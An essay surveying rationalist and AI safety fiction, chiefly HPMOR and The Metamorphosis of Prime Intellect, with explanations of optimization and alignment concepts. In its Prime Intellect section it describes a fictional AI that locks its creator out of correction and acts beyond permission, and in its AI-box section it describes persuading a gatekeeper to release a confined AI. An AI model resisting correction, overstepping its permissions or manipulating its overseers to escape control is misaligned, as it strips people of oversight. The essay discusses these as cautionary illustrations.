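# Fiction written inside the rationalist and AI safety communities

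## What this fiction is and where it was written

Since the late 2000s, members of the rationalist community and the neighboring AI safety community have written stories to explain how they think about reasoning and advanced artificial intelligence. The stories include a Harry Potter fan fiction, a My Little Pony novella, a tale of first contact with aliens, fables, long role-played serials and short accounts of AI systems taking control of the world. Most of this fiction appeared free online, much of it in installments.

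The rationalist community took shape around two websites. In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about systematic errors in human judgment. *rat traps*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, traces the style of blogging that followed to the blog's comments section. In 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts to start a new forum, LessWrong. His posts became known as the Sequences, and other members added their own on probability, decision-making and the danger that machines smarter than people might pose.

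The AI safety community is wider and more professional than the rationalist community. It includes the researchers, engineers, policy staff and funders who work to keep advanced AI from doing catastrophic harm, many of whom have no tie to LessWrong. But the two communities share people and institutions. Yudkowsky helped create the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, also runs the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical work, and maintains hpmor.com, which hosts the rationalist community's best-known novel.

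### From blogs to fan fiction archives

The first long story, *Three Worlds Collide*, came out before LessWrong opened. Yudkowsky (2009) posted the opening of this first-contact novella, which has eight parts and two alternative endings, on 30 January 2009 and added roughly a part a day. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*, a test version of LessWrong went live on 26 February, while the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, dates the founding to early March. The novella therefore ran on Overcoming Bias, among essays on bias and ethics. One commenter complained that the blog had jumped the shark and that Yudkowsky should have waited for LessWrong.

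Yudkowsky published his next big project, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), on FanFiction.Net, a general fan fiction archive that already had an audience. It ran from 28 February 2010 to 14 March 2015. He signed it "Less Wrong" so that the byline advertised the forum. On the novel's *More Info* page, he refers readers who want to learn what his Harry knows to the Sequences, and lets other writers take whatever they like from his fan fiction. Several used the method with other characters. Among the works that followed, the *Rational Fic* entry on Fanlore, a fan culture wiki, lists Alicorn's *Luminosity*, which reworks *Twilight*, and Alexander Wales's *The Metropolitan Man*, which is about Superman.

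*Friendship is Optimal* took a similar route in 2012. Its author, who writes as Iceman, first showed the draft to LessWrong readers, some of whom helped edit it. Iceman then submitted it to FIMFiction, where moderators accept or reject stories. FIMFiction opened in July 2011 and held 86,009 stories four years later, according to the *My Little Pony* entry in Kris Yotam's wiki. Most people who came across the novella there were probably looking for *My Little Pony* stories.

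Other work has appeared on smaller sites. Roger Williams keeps his novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* on a personal site. Glowfic, in which two or more authors take turns writing and each voices their own characters, has its own site, glowfic.com, where a story looks like a forum thread. A dedicated archive, rationalfiction.io, opened in 2015 and was defunct by 2020. Newer writers tend to combine venues. In the LessWrong discussion *what are the best ways to publish rational fiction nowadays*, one author describes starting a serial on RoyalRoad, a site for web novels, and immediately announcing it on the Reddit forum r/rational, which brought a few hundred viewers to the first chapter. Another participant notes that LessWrong itself still publishes a fair amount of fiction, citing the AI researcher Richard Ngo as an example. Ngo has since released his stories as a printed collection,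 *The Gentle Romance*, which he announced in *Book Announcement* (2025).

### What makes a story "rational"

In rational fiction, characters solve problems by reasoning, in a world with consistent rules that they and the reader can discover. Rationalist fiction is also meant to teach readers that kind of reasoning. Writers and readers use the two terms loosely, but the difference matters when judging a story, because a logical plot doesn't necessarily teach readers how to reason.

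Yudkowsky set the stricter standard in March 2009, a year before HPMOR, in an essay titled *Rationalist Fiction*. He complained that nobody can go home and do what Sherlock Holmes does, since Holmes finds the right clues and completes long chains of deduction as if by magic. He preferred A. E. van Vogt's *Null-A* novels, for reasons that amount to a three-part test. The hero's skill has to come from training that other people in the story share, not from a freak gift. The author has to state at least some of the principles. The reader has to see the hero apply them at the moment of decision, whereas Holmes explains himself afterward. Yudkowsky could think of only one other book that passed, Marc Stiegler's *David's Sling*, and he put this down to the fact that an author has to know an interesting reasoning technique in order to show one.

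A reader replied in defense of Holmes, arguing that a typical story contains two deductions. Holmes first astonishes a client with a deduction and explains it, and that explanation is the template for the second, which solves the case from details already in the text. This is a good answer to the charge that Holmes's methods are hidden, but a weaker answer to the charge that they would fail in real life, where no author guarantees that each inference is correct. Another commenter made that point against Holmes's maxim about eliminating the impossible, arguing that what remains is often less likely than a mistake in the elimination.

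The genre works by a few rules that depend on one another. The world must be consistent, because if magic or technology can do anything the plot requires, no clue narrows down the answer and thinking is pointless. The opposition must be competent, or the hero wins through other people's stupidity. Yudkowsky calls his version of this the First Law of Fanfiction, under which anything that strengthens the protagonist must worsen the challenge. He illustrates it on the *More Info* page: "You can't make Frodo a Jedi without giving Sauron the Death Star." In *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore*, an interview with Gretta (2025), he described leaving Harry strong and improving the people around him, rather than adding a compensating flaw such as cluelessness about feelings, as a conventional author might have. Hermione therefore beats Harry in every class except broomstick riding.

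The last rule is fair play, which the genre inherits from detective fiction. The reader should have enough information to solve the problem before the characters do. The Alignment Forum builds its short definition of the genre around this rule, but the moderators of r/rational list fair-play mysteries only among the things their members enjoy. They treat rationality as a quality that any story can have to a greater or lesser degree. They require no single feature, though they give several typical ones, including clear motives and a climax with an intelligent solution.

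Fanlore records the objection that this definition is too loose to distinguish rational fiction from other good fiction, since good storytelling always needs consistent worlds and plausible characters. The objection has force against rational fiction in the broad sense. Rationalist fiction is easier to distinguish because it tries to teach a method that the reader could use the next day, which most good novels don't attempt.

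### The main works in order

| Date | Work | Author | In a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* | Roger Williams | A computer with godlike power obeys Asimov's laws of robotics |
| 2005 | *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* | Nick Bostrom | A fable in which the dragon stands for aging and death |
| May 2008 | *That Alien Message* | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Humanity takes the part of a fast-thinking AI |
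| January–February 2009 | *Three Worlds Collide* | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Humans meet two alien species with incompatible morals |
| February 2010–March 2015 | *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Harry arrives at Hogwarts with a training in science |
| 2010 | *Luminosity* | Alicorn | *Twilight* with a Bella who studies her own mind |
| November 2012 | *Friendship is Optimal* | Iceman | An AI satisfies human values through friendship and ponies |
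| 2014 | *The Metropolitan Man* | Alexander Wales | Lex Luthor regards Superman as a danger to the species |
| 2016–2017 | *Unsong* | Scott Alexander | A comic novel in which kabbalah works |
| from 2021 | *Project Lawful* | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Lintamande | A glowfic serial about a stranger in a fantasy world |
| March 2022 | *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* | Gwern Branwen | An AI takeover, step by step |
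| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | A dated scenario of AI companies automating their own research |
| November 2025 | *The Gentle Romance* (announced) | Ngo | Stories about identity under rapid technological change |

Yudkowsky wrote or co-wrote four of the thirteen works in the table, including the longest. According to the account on the EA Forum, he made fan fiction his main occupation around 2013. He also wrote the genre's manual, a series of Tumblr posts on how to write intelligent characters, which katydee (2014), in *[LINK] Yudkowsky's Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters* shared on LessWrong. Any general statement about "the community's fiction" is therefore largely about his work, and the other nine works are a useful check on it.

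### Insiders, adopted outsiders and lookalikes

Most of the works in the table are by people who belonged to the rationalist or AI safety communities when they wrote them. Williams is an exception because he wrote his novel in 1994, before those communities existed. The earliest entry in the Timelines Wiki chronology, an essay by Yudkowsky on superhuman intelligence, dates from November 1996. The novel is included because its subject, a machine that follows its instructions into disaster, became the community's subject. In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, a note he later added alongside the novel, Williams observes that people had since begun to plan in earnest for the sort of event he had imagined, and he goes through his fictional programmer's mistakes in their vocabulary. Since the novel predates LessWrong, the likelier common source for what it shares with later stories is older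 science fiction, above all Isaac Asimov's robot stories.

Other books share the style but don't set out to teach LessWrong's methods or argue for its view of AI. *Mother of Learning* (2011–2020), by Domagoj Kurmaić, follows a student of magic who relives the same month until he has learned enough to escape it. *Worm* (2011–2013), by Wildbow, a pen name, is a superhero serial about a girl who controls insects and wins by ingenuity. Both have rule-bound powers and capable enemies, and fans of rational fiction recommend them. A commenter on katydee's post relays a secondhand story that someone showed Wildbow the guide to intelligent characters and he replied that he just does what feels natural. Readers have stretched the label further to include Andy Weir's *The Martian* and Ted Chiang's *Exhalation*. Such lists show the community's taste but aren't evidence of its influence, so an argument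 about what this fiction did to its readers should leave them out.

### Ideas the stories take for granted

Much of the fiction about AI is written for readers who know a small technical vocabulary. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length proposal from 2001, has a glossary of more than forty pages and a reading list of fiction with relevant plot elements.

An **optimizer** is a system that searches for whatever action scores highest on some measure. For example, a route planner compares many routes and returns the fastest. The system need not be conscious or have feelings about the result. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky credits this idea with ending his early mistakes about AI. He had been contrasting natural selection, which is blind, with intelligence, which looks ahead. Seen as optimization, both push the world toward some outcomes over others, and neither has to resemble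 a human mind.

A **utility function** is the measure in its most general form, a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that a higher number means more preferred. Where results are uncertain, the optimizer weighs each number by its probability and adds them up. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*, the expected utility is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

and the optimizer takes the action with the largest total. Suppose a program manages a clinic, and its utility is minus the average number of minutes that patients spend in the waiting room. Better scheduling would bring the average down to 12 minutes, for a utility of −12. Locking the waiting room would bring it to zero, with a 10 percent risk that someone forces the door at a busy hour and the average goes to 60. The expected utility of the lock is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−60) = −6, which is higher than −12, and so the program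 locks the door. Nothing in the number registers the people queuing in the street. This is literal optimization, the pursuit of an objective exactly as stated, including where it departs from what its author wanted, and several of the stories have it at their center.

The **orthogonality thesis**, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. A sufficiently intelligent program might well see that the clinic's managers meant something else, but on this view, understanding what they meant gives it no reason to care. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it does not imply that every goal is equally likely, or that any particular way of building AI will produce a bad one. Those who reject it generally hold that a mind that really understood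 ethics would be moved by it.

If intelligence does not bring good goals with it, someone has to give an AI those goals. **Friendly AI** is Yudkowsky's name for an AI whose goals make its actions good for people and which keeps those goals as it grows more powerful. This is hardest to achieve with a "seed AI", a program that can improve its own design, because an error in the first version may affect all the later ones, which may be too powerful for anyone to correct.

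Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI's goal should be to do what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, an idea he called **coherent extrapolated volition**. For example, if a guest orders a dish without knowing that it contains something she is allergic to, the AI would serve her the dish she would have chosen had she known. "Extrapolated" refers to this step from actual to better-informed wishes. "Coherent" means that the AI would act where the better-informed wishes of different people agree. Nobody knows how to compute this, or whether people's wishes would converge or drift further apart with more knowledge.

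An **upload** is a human mind copied onto a computer and run there. The usual picture is a brain scan detailed enough to capture whatever matters for thought, followed by a simulation of what the scan recorded. The idea depends on a mind being a process that silicon could carry out as well as neurons, and people who accept this still disagree about whether the upload is the original person or a new one with the same memories. Uploads are useful to storytellers because an author can pause an uploaded character, restore her from a backup, edit her or run a thousand of her at once. In "Lentando", one of the stories in Ngo's collection, the heroine's copies work to hold the world together although each of them is due for deletion.

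## Teaching reasoning through a plot: Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality

HPMOR changes one marriage in J. K. Rowling's story and works out the consequences. Harry's aunt Petunia marries an Oxford professor instead of Vernon Dursley, and they raise the orphaned Harry on science. At eleven he learns that magic exists and goes to Hogwarts intending to find out how it works. The novel covers one school year in 122 chapters and more than 660,000 words.

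The first half is largely a school comedy. Harry runs experiments on magic with Hermione Granger, tries to argue Draco Malfoy out of his father's politics, and becomes the favorite of Professor Quirrell, the cold, brilliant teacher of Defense. Then the story darkens. Harry helps Quirrell break a prisoner out of the wizards' jail, Hermione stands trial for an attempted murder she didn't commit, and a troll kills her. Quirrell turns out to be Voldemort, and the last chapters follow Harry's efforts to survive him and bring Hermione back to life.

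Many chapters are named after concepts, such as "Belief in Belief" or "Reductionism", and several share titles with essays in Yudkowsky's Sequences, where readers can find the argument without the story.

### The 2-4-6 task

The clearest lesson comes in chapter 8, *Positive Bias*, when Harry meets Hermione on the school train and offers her a guessing game. The game comes from an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. He told people that 2-4-6 fitted a rule he had in mind about triplets of numbers. They proposed triplets of their own, learned whether each one fitted, and announced the rule when they felt sure. The rule was only that the numbers go up, but most people first announced a narrower one.

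Harry writes his rule on a sheet of paper, folds it and gives it to Hermione, so that he can't change it later. He tells her that he is Nature and the rule is one of his laws. She tries 4-6-8, 10-12-14, 1-3-5 and −3, −1, 1. Harry says yes to all four, and she answers that the numbers increase by two each time. Harry remarks that only 20 percent of adults get this right. She tries 2-5-8 and 10-20-30, and after two more yeses she changes her answer to say that the numbers go up by equal steps. Then she unfolds the paper and reads "Three real numbers in increasing order, lowest to highest."

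Hermione feels cheated, but she can't find a false answer. Harry explains that she kept inventing triplets that fit her rule and never tried one that broke it. She never got a "no", so "any three numbers" would have fitted her results equally well.

Every triplet that goes up by equal steps also fits the true rule, which is only that the numbers go up. Any triplet that obeyed Hermione's guess was therefore certain to get a yes, and no number of them could have shown her that the guess was wrong. She needed to try one that broke it, such as 1-2-10. Harry's diagnosis is slightly unfair to her, because 2-5-8 did break her first guess, and the yes it received showed her that "up by two" was too narrow, but she didn't test her second guess the same way.

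A LessWrong post, *A simpler way to think about positive test bias*, calls Yudkowsky's advice to look for the negative confusing, and suggests asking instead how to find out whether a hypothesis is too strong, meaning that it excludes too much. This is better advice, since triplets that fit the guess are sometimes the right ones to try. If Hermione had guessed "increasing numbers" when the true rule was "increasing even numbers", 1-2-3 would have fitted her guess and shown that it was wrong. When people fail the task, their mistake is understandable, because anyone who has done number puzzles has learned that the answer is usually a neat pattern, and 2-4-6 looks like one.

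As teaching, the scene meets the standard Yudkowsky had set for rationalist fiction the year before. The reader has the same evidence as Hermione, can stop and guess, and has probably made the mistake before Harry names it. Hermione is also the best student in the book, so the mistake doesn't look like stupidity. But Yudkowsky's essay on the same task, also called *Positive Bias*, gives a reason to doubt that the lesson lasts. He writes that people can hear lectures on the bias for days and still miss it in the moment, because the mistake happens below the level of words. A scene that catches readers making the mistake ought to do better than a lecture, though it works only once per reader. To find out whether they learned anything, someone would have to give them a problem with the same structure but different details some weeks later.

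### Testing blood purity with Draco

The experiment in HPMOR's *Chapter 23* is more ambitious. Draco believes that wizards have grown weaker since Hogwarts was founded because they marry Muggles, people without magic. Harry has a test for this explanation, which is one of six he has written down. Others are that magic itself is fading and that wizards have lost the knowledge of powerful spells.

If many genes each contribute a little magic, then two Squibs, who come from wizarding families but can't cast spells, should only occasionally have a child who can. If instead a single gene decides it, and wizards have two magical copies while Squibs have one, then each Squib parent passes on the magical copy half the time, and the chance of a wizard child is ½ × ½, or a quarter. Draco has asked the castle's portraits about Squib couples and collected 28 children's results on a parchment. Harry refuses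 to look at it until he has explained the theory and stated his prediction, so that Draco can be sure he didn't fit the theory to the data. He predicts about seven wizards, and the parchment lists six.

That is a properly run test, and better than most fictional science. How much it proves depends on how often two Squibs would have a wizard child under the many-gene theory, which Harry never specifies. If one child in twenty would be a wizard, Draco's data favor the single gene by about 86 to 1. If it is one in ten, they favor it by only about 4 to 1. The sample is also doubtful, since it comes from portraits who would admit to having Squib friends, and people may well remember the surprising wizard child better than his ordinary siblings. Harry allows for none of this. He then concludes that knowledge is being lost, mostly because he has crossed off the other five items on a list he wrote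 himself. This is Sherlock Holmes's method of elimination, which fails if the true explanation isn't on the list. The experiment that should have tested directly whether knowledge was being lost had failed, because an ancient enchantment, the Interdict of Merlin, stops anyone from learning powerful spells from books.

The chapter is best at showing how painful it is to change one's mind. Draco accuses Harry of a trick and announces that he still believes in blood purity. Harry answers with the story of a man who claims to keep an invisible dragon. The man always knows in advance which test results he will have to explain away, so some part of him expects to find no dragon. Draco already has an excuse ready for why Hermione would resemble her Muggle parents. He sees the point and knocks Harry down. He will now have to lie to his father for years. Harry admits from the floor that he had expected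 to have months to teach Draco how to make being wrong hurt less.

### The eraser

Wizards in the novel can Transfigure one object into another, but only if they change the whole object. In Chapter 28, Harry decides that this rule makes no sense, since an object is just a collection of atoms and so is any part of it. He puts his wand to an eraser and tries to turn one spot into steel. He thinks about atoms, then reminds himself that the solid eraser he sees is a picture in his brain, then that "eraser" is a label on his mental map and corresponds to nothing separate in the world. None of this works, and neither does thinking about quantum mechanics. A patch of metal finally appears when he pictures the world according to timeless physics, a speculative approach in which time is not fundamental.

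In the most detailed hostile review of the book, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, su3su2u1, a Tumblr writer with some training in physics, calls this way of solving problems Aristotelian. The reviewer says that Harry mostly looks at things, thinks very hard and knows the answer, and that this is a terrible thing to teach by example. The criticism fits the eraser episode. Harry starts out certain that the limit is in wizards' heads, and each failure only makes him think harder in the same direction. Hermione's mistake was to stop too early after six yeses, whereas Harry keeps his theory through one no after another. He turns out to be right because Yudkowsky decided that wands respond to timeless physics, which no reader could have worked out from anything known about physics or wands.

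A reader in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, part 20* noticed that Harry made both of his great improvements to existing spells by ignoring what wizards believe and concentrating on what he believes. (The other is a form of the Patronus charm that destroys Dementors, the soul-eating guards of the jail.) su3su2u1 credits the blogger nostalgebraist with the general objection. Someone who discovers that magic is real has learned that his old sense of what is likely is unreliable, so his snap judgments should often fail, but Harry's keep succeeding.

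Yudkowsky seems to have anticipated some of this. The chapter begins with a month of failures, including Hermione's attempt to make an Alzheimer's drug and Harry's secret attempt to make a desktop nanofactory. By his own count, Harry has made one discovery worth mentioning, how magic is inherited. While he works on the eraser, Hermione realizes that they have been breaking the most basic safety rule of Transfiguration by trying new ideas without a teacher, and she runs back to get him out of the room. Afterward she observes that he succeeded because he had read a lot of books, not because of their experiments, and Harry has no reply. When he takes the idea to his teachers, they seal him in with his own air supply before letting him try it.

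One of the book's characters sees what is wrong with the hero's method, but the book rewards the method anyway. Readers can learn to test a hypothesis from the scenes with Hermione and Draco, which include the numbers, but the eraser scene is a poor guide to how people make discoveries.

### The Mirror and the Vow

Yudkowsky's ideas about AI turn up all through the climax of HPMOR, though the story contains no artificial intelligence. The most open reference is the magic mirror that guards the Philosopher's Stone. According to its backward inscription in Rowling's book, the mirror shows "not your face but your heart's desire." HPMOR's *Chapter 109* replaces "your heart's desire" with "your coherent extrapolated volition," Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. Harry reads the words aloud and feels that he understands them, but he can't connect them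 to anything else he knows.

Quirrell then tells him a legend. Some people in Atlantis foresaw the end of their world and tried to build a device with unlimited power to grant wishes. The vastly harder part was making it avoid the disasters that any sane person would expect. The project won occasional praise, but nearly everyone else in Atlantis ignored it because they thought they had more important things to do. The few who worked on it put up with conditions that Quirrell calls "pointlessly annoying" rather than dramatic, and they ran out of time.

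This is a portrait of early AI safety work as Yudkowsky saw it, including the working conditions. It's funny and rather bitter. Yudkowsky also asserts, without argument, that making a powerful wish-granter safe is harder than making it powerful, which is the claim a skeptic would dispute.

The Mirror corresponds only in part to the AI proposal. In all the legends, nobody can instruct it to favor a particular person, so it has to treat everyone by the same rule, much as an AI built on the proposal would serve people in general and not its makers. But it shows a world in which one of the viewer's present desires has come true, which is closer to the heart's desire shown by Rowling's mirror than to what a better-informed version of the viewer would want. Quirrell guesses that the display is a safety feature, which makes sense because people who can see the result of a wish before it is granted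 may decide against it.

The Unbreakable Vow is a more practical safeguard. Voldemort has heard prophecies that Harry will destroy the world, so before trying to kill him, he forces Harry to swear a magically binding oath not to destroy it or take any chances with its survival. Harry can set the oath aside only if he thinks keeping it would itself lead to the world's destruction, and if a friend agrees after he has told them everything honestly. Read as AI design, the oath is a constraint that binds a powerful agent whatever else it wants, with an exception that requires a second opinion. Voldemort doesn't trust the oath alone, and orders Harry's death as soon as it is sworn.

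An agent that took the Vow's "no chances" literally could hardly act at all, because almost anything a powerful agent does carries some tiny probability of disaster. The Vow is usable because magic enforces it as Harry understands it, common sense included, and nobody knows how to guarantee that in a machine. Near the end of the novel, Harry wants to lift some of the secrecy around magic, and the Vow stops him. su3su2u1 finds this incoherent, because secrecy is also the book's explanation for the wizards' stagnation and their failure to end death long ago. But the scene could equally be a realistic picture of a safety constraint, which prevents some good things along with the bad ones.

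### The AI-box experiment and the final exam

Some people have proposed keeping a dangerous AI harmless by confining it to a sealed computer, where it can only exchange text with a human gatekeeper. Yudkowsky doubted that the gatekeeper would hold out, and in 2002 he began testing this with a role-playing game. He played the AI, and a volunteer who felt sure of refusing to release it played the gatekeeper. They typed messages to each other for a couple of hours, and the gatekeeper could win by saying no until the time ran out. Some gatekeepers still let him out. The players kept the conversations secret, so outsiders can't judge what persuaded the gatekeepers. A handful of games can show that a confident person can fail in the role, but not how often people would fail or what a real AI would say.

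Chapter 113 puts Harry in the position of the AI in Yudkowsky's game. He stands naked before Voldemort and 36 Death Eaters, holding only his wand. They will fire if he raises it or speaks anything except Parseltongue, the language of snakes. Voldemort has heard from prophecy that the world may end if Harry lives. He has an advantage over the game's gatekeepers, because nobody can lie in Parseltongue.

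Yudkowsky stopped the story there and set his readers what he called their final exam. The chapter went up on 28 February 2015, five years to the day after the first, and readers had 60 hours to post a way for Harry to escape immediate death. If someone found a viable one, the story would continue to chapter 121. Otherwise they would get "a shorter and sadder ending." Harry had to save himself using abilities the book had already shown, and nothing he said could change what Voldemort wanted. Yudkowsky also alluded to the box game, ruling out answers in which Harry persuaded Voldemort "to let him out of the box" unless the reader could work out how.

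One LessWrong thread alone drew 508 comments. Some readers treated the scene as an AI-box game and wrote dialogue in which Harry bargains with the secret of his Patronus, or argues that a prophecy about tearing apart the stars describes a future civilization using them for fuel. One pointed out that winning the game had always depended on finding a particular gatekeeper's weakness, rather than an argument that sounds good to a bystander, and that Voldemort's weakness was his terror of dying. Others suggested weapons, including a bullet Transfigured already in flight so that Harry wouldn't need a gun.

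In the published solution, Harry stalls in Parseltongue while he Transfigures a thread too fine to see. He loops it around the Death Eaters, turns it into carbon nanotubes and pulls it tight, killing them. He also disables Voldemort and later erases his memory. Everything needed for this is in chapter 28, which Yudkowsky had written years earlier: the ability to change part of an object, a nanotube thread that holds up a hundred kilograms, and a passing remark that a Transfigured rod can shorten while it lifts a weight. In the same chapter, Dumbledore tells Harry to keep his discovery quiet because it may one day be his critical advantage.

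That is fair play by the rules of detective fiction, but some readers disagreed. They complained that the book had said air can't be Transfigured and that the exam forbade new powers, both of which seemed to steer them away from spells altogether. su3su2u1 thought that the proposed answers, including Yudkowsky's, all relied on magic whose limits he had never properly defined. These critics have a point, because a reader could find the materials but couldn't check how fast Harry could make the thread or whether Voldemort would notice, so only Yudkowsky could say whether an answer worked.

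The exam measured less than its name suggests, because the full ending required only one good answer from a very large crowd. Most readers could have had no idea how to solve it. It was still a good exercise, though not the first of its kind. In *Methods of Rationality predictions*, Gwern Branwen collected forecasts that fans had recorded about the plot, such as how Harry would rescue Hermione from her trial, so that they could later check their accuracy.

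The instructions also acknowledge a limit of the genre. Under Vinge's Principle, which they cite, anyone who knows exactly what a smart mind would do must be at least that smart. Harry could therefore think of only what a reader could think of, and the same limit had applied to Yudkowsky all along. An author can still make a character look cleverer than himself, as HPMOR does, both by spending a month on what the character works out in a minute and by arranging for the character's guess to be correct.

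### Praise, complaints and the author's own list

Many readers love the book. Clearer Thinking (2015), which makes free decision-making tools, recommended it as a way to learn dozens of concepts about reasoning. The science fiction novelist David Brin called it subtle, dramatic and stimulating. Some community members were less enthusiastic. A commenter in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, February 2015* thought the characters were wonderfully realized but the plots were always a little weaker than those characters deserved, and advised people to enjoy what the book does well.

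su3su2u1 gave it one and a half stars out of five. The review does allow that some of the reworkings of Rowling are clever. For example, since powerful spells can't pass through books, Slytherin left his monster in the Chamber of Secrets to hand on what he knew. It also praises the action scenes and finds the explanation of one bias, the fundamental attribution error, decent. Its main complaint is that the science is often wrong. When Professor McGonagall turns into a cat, Harry protests that she has violated the conservation of energy, and that giving this up "destroys unitarity", the rule that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to one. The review answers that conservation of energy comes from the laws of physics staying the same over time, and that probabilities can add up perfectly well without it. That is correct. It adds that levitating Harry's father a moment earlier had broken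 the same law, which didn't seem to bother Harry.

The error damages Harry's authority more than it damages the lessons on bias, since a reader who can't check the physics has to take his word for it. The jargon is a separate problem. At the bank, Harry says he is doing a "Fermi calculation", a rough estimate from a few known quantities. su3su2u1 suggests that the reader would learn more by following him through the estimate. The 2-4-6 scene handles this better by presenting the experience before the term.

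The review also objects that Harry's wins come too easily. Harry finds that wizards exchange gold and silver coins at a rate far from the Muggle one, so anyone could get rich by trading between the two markets. The idea is neat, but it works only because Yudkowsky made the goblin bankers too dim to have noticed. The genre requires competent opponents, and while Voldemort and Quirrell's students may qualify, wizarding society often doesn't.

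Harry himself is arrogant and talks down to nearly everyone. When the podcast We Want MoR reached chapter 8 in 2019, its hosts wondered whether readers were meant to like him or hate him. The text gives some support to both. By chapter 109 the narrator concedes that for all his good intentions Harry has "mostly shown himself so far to be an idiot." This answers the charge that Yudkowsky thinks his hero is always right. But Harry's fallibility also makes the book harder to learn from, because a newcomer can't easily tell which of his confident speeches are lessons and which are mistakes.

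Yudkowsky has given more than one account of what the book was for. He told a journalist that the plot popped into his head while he was reading a lot of Harry Potter fan fiction. But in *Author’s Note 119*, written four days before the end, Yudkowsky (2015) also mentions in passing that a Harry Potter fan fiction was a good way to recruit mathematics olympiad contestants to work on AI alignment. Both accounts can be true, and the note suggests that the book went better while he took it lightly. He wrote the first 365,000 words in nine months, alongside other work, but slowed down enormously after chapter 63.

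Yudkowsky listed several mistakes he made in writing the book. He read the reviews, and the pleasure of reading them replaced the pleasure of writing. He promised chapters on a schedule. He began to hold what he calls a "wacky fanfiction" to the standards of people who were praising it as great literature. He also got bogged down in foreshadowing, some of it for plot points he had devised when he was a less skilled writer. For his next book, he planned to foreshadow only hidden facts about the world, which characters can discover at any time, and to leave future events undecided. He had also enjoyed what readers on Reddit could do together, and was looking for software that would let them decide what a character does next.

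## A command obeyed to the letter: The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect

In Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a programmer named Lawrence builds a computer that must follow Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The computer applies the laws as it understands them, with far more power than Lawrence expected it to have. It makes everyone immortal and leaves some people with nothing to live for. The characters can't rely on common sense to make the laws workable, as they can with the Unbreakable Vow in HPMOR.

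The computer is a literal optimizer, like the program that locked the clinic's waiting room. That program is doing what the clinic asked and bears the patients no ill will. The fault is in the instruction, so a cleverer program would only keep the patients out more effectively. People easily mistake such a machine for a malicious, mistaken or disobedient one. A malicious program would want the patients to suffer. A mistaken one might believe that they liked standing in the street, and it would stop once someone corrected it. A disobedient one would have dropped the task.

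### From bodyguard to god

Asimov worked out the Three Laws in 1940 with the editor John W. Campbell, according to Clarke's website. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm." The Second requires it to obey human orders, and the Third to protect itself. The laws are ranked, so a robot must obey orders "except where such orders would conflict with the First Law," as quoted in Schools Wikipedia's *Three Laws of Robotics* (2007).

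Lawrence wants to keep the military from using his work to guide missiles, so he builds the laws deeply enough into his computers' memories that removing them would probably wreck the machine. His largest computer, Prime Intellect, becomes a television celebrity. After a gunman opens fire in a studio where Lawrence is appearing, Prime Intellect refuses to go on a stage with him again, even when he threatens to make it an order. Lawrence could edit the memory that links live television with snipers, but he leaves it alone because he is so proud of the computer's first independent act.

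The chipmaker that paid for the hardware wants results it can sell, and threatens to close the project. Prime Intellect looks for something useful to offer. By studying the company's faster-than-light chips, it discovers in less than a minute how to move matter at will, and it teleports a general out of the room without asking him. Lawrence opens the Debugger, his tool for editing the computer's mind, and tries to add some rules. Prime Intellect accepts bans on altering people without their permission and on reading their minds. It rejects a ban on using technology to change people's surroundings without their permission, because that conflicts with something the First Law already requires.

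Caroline Hubert, who is 106 and dying of cancer, is in a nearby hospital, where her heart has stopped after a nurse gave her an overdose of morphine. Prime Intellect squeezes her heart from a distance, removes the morphine from her body molecule by molecule, and then removes the tumors. It needs more computing power to do more, so it copies its circuits into spare silicon. It reads a medical encyclopedia and learns that Caroline's remaining problem is old age, which will kill everyone else too unless something prevents it.

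The wording of the First Law is the same, but the law now requires far more of Prime Intellect. A robot that can only carry a stretcher can prevent few deaths, whereas Prime Intellect controls all matter, so it allows every death it doesn't prevent. The clause about inaction, which made it a bodyguard in the television studio, now obliges it to abolish death.

In an event the characters call the Change, Prime Intellect rebuilds the universe as a simulation in which it can restore anyone who dies. It also shuts down about four hundred worlds with alien life, because the aliens might one day do to humanity what humanity's computer has done to them, and it treats even a very small risk of so great a harm as decisive. Prime Intellect has nothing against the aliens and may well be right about the risk. But Lawrence had defined "human" in a way that left aliens out, which nobody thought would matter,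 so Prime Intellect gives their deaths no weight. This is the clearest case of literal optimization in the book.

### The lock-out

Prime Intellect shuts Lawrence out of the Debugger on that first night, while it is working on Caroline. Six centuries later he can still look at its mind but can't change it. In his note on the Singularity, Williams mentions the novel's "Second Law lock-out" without explaining it, but the story makes the mechanism fairly clear. Prime Intellect must obey an order only if the order doesn't conflict with the First Law, so it has to refuse an order to let someone rewrite its laws if it thinks the rewrite might lead to someone's harm. Humans therefore lose control when they disagree with the machine about what counts as harm, which is when they most want to edit it.

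Williams adds that theorists of Friendly AI had since worked on goal systems that might prevent this, and that by their standards Prime Intellect is badly under-engineered. Its laws don't distinguish local goals, which belong to a particular task, from "supergoals", which define an AI's purpose and ethics. It serves people's immediate desires, which might be good enough for a machine that only has to pass for human in conversation. He also blames Lawrence, who had the tools to install a better ethical system but didn't, and who let the machine run when he might have stopped it. In the novel, Lawrence thinks of the circuit breakers in the basement but can't bring himself to trip them, because he loves what he has made.

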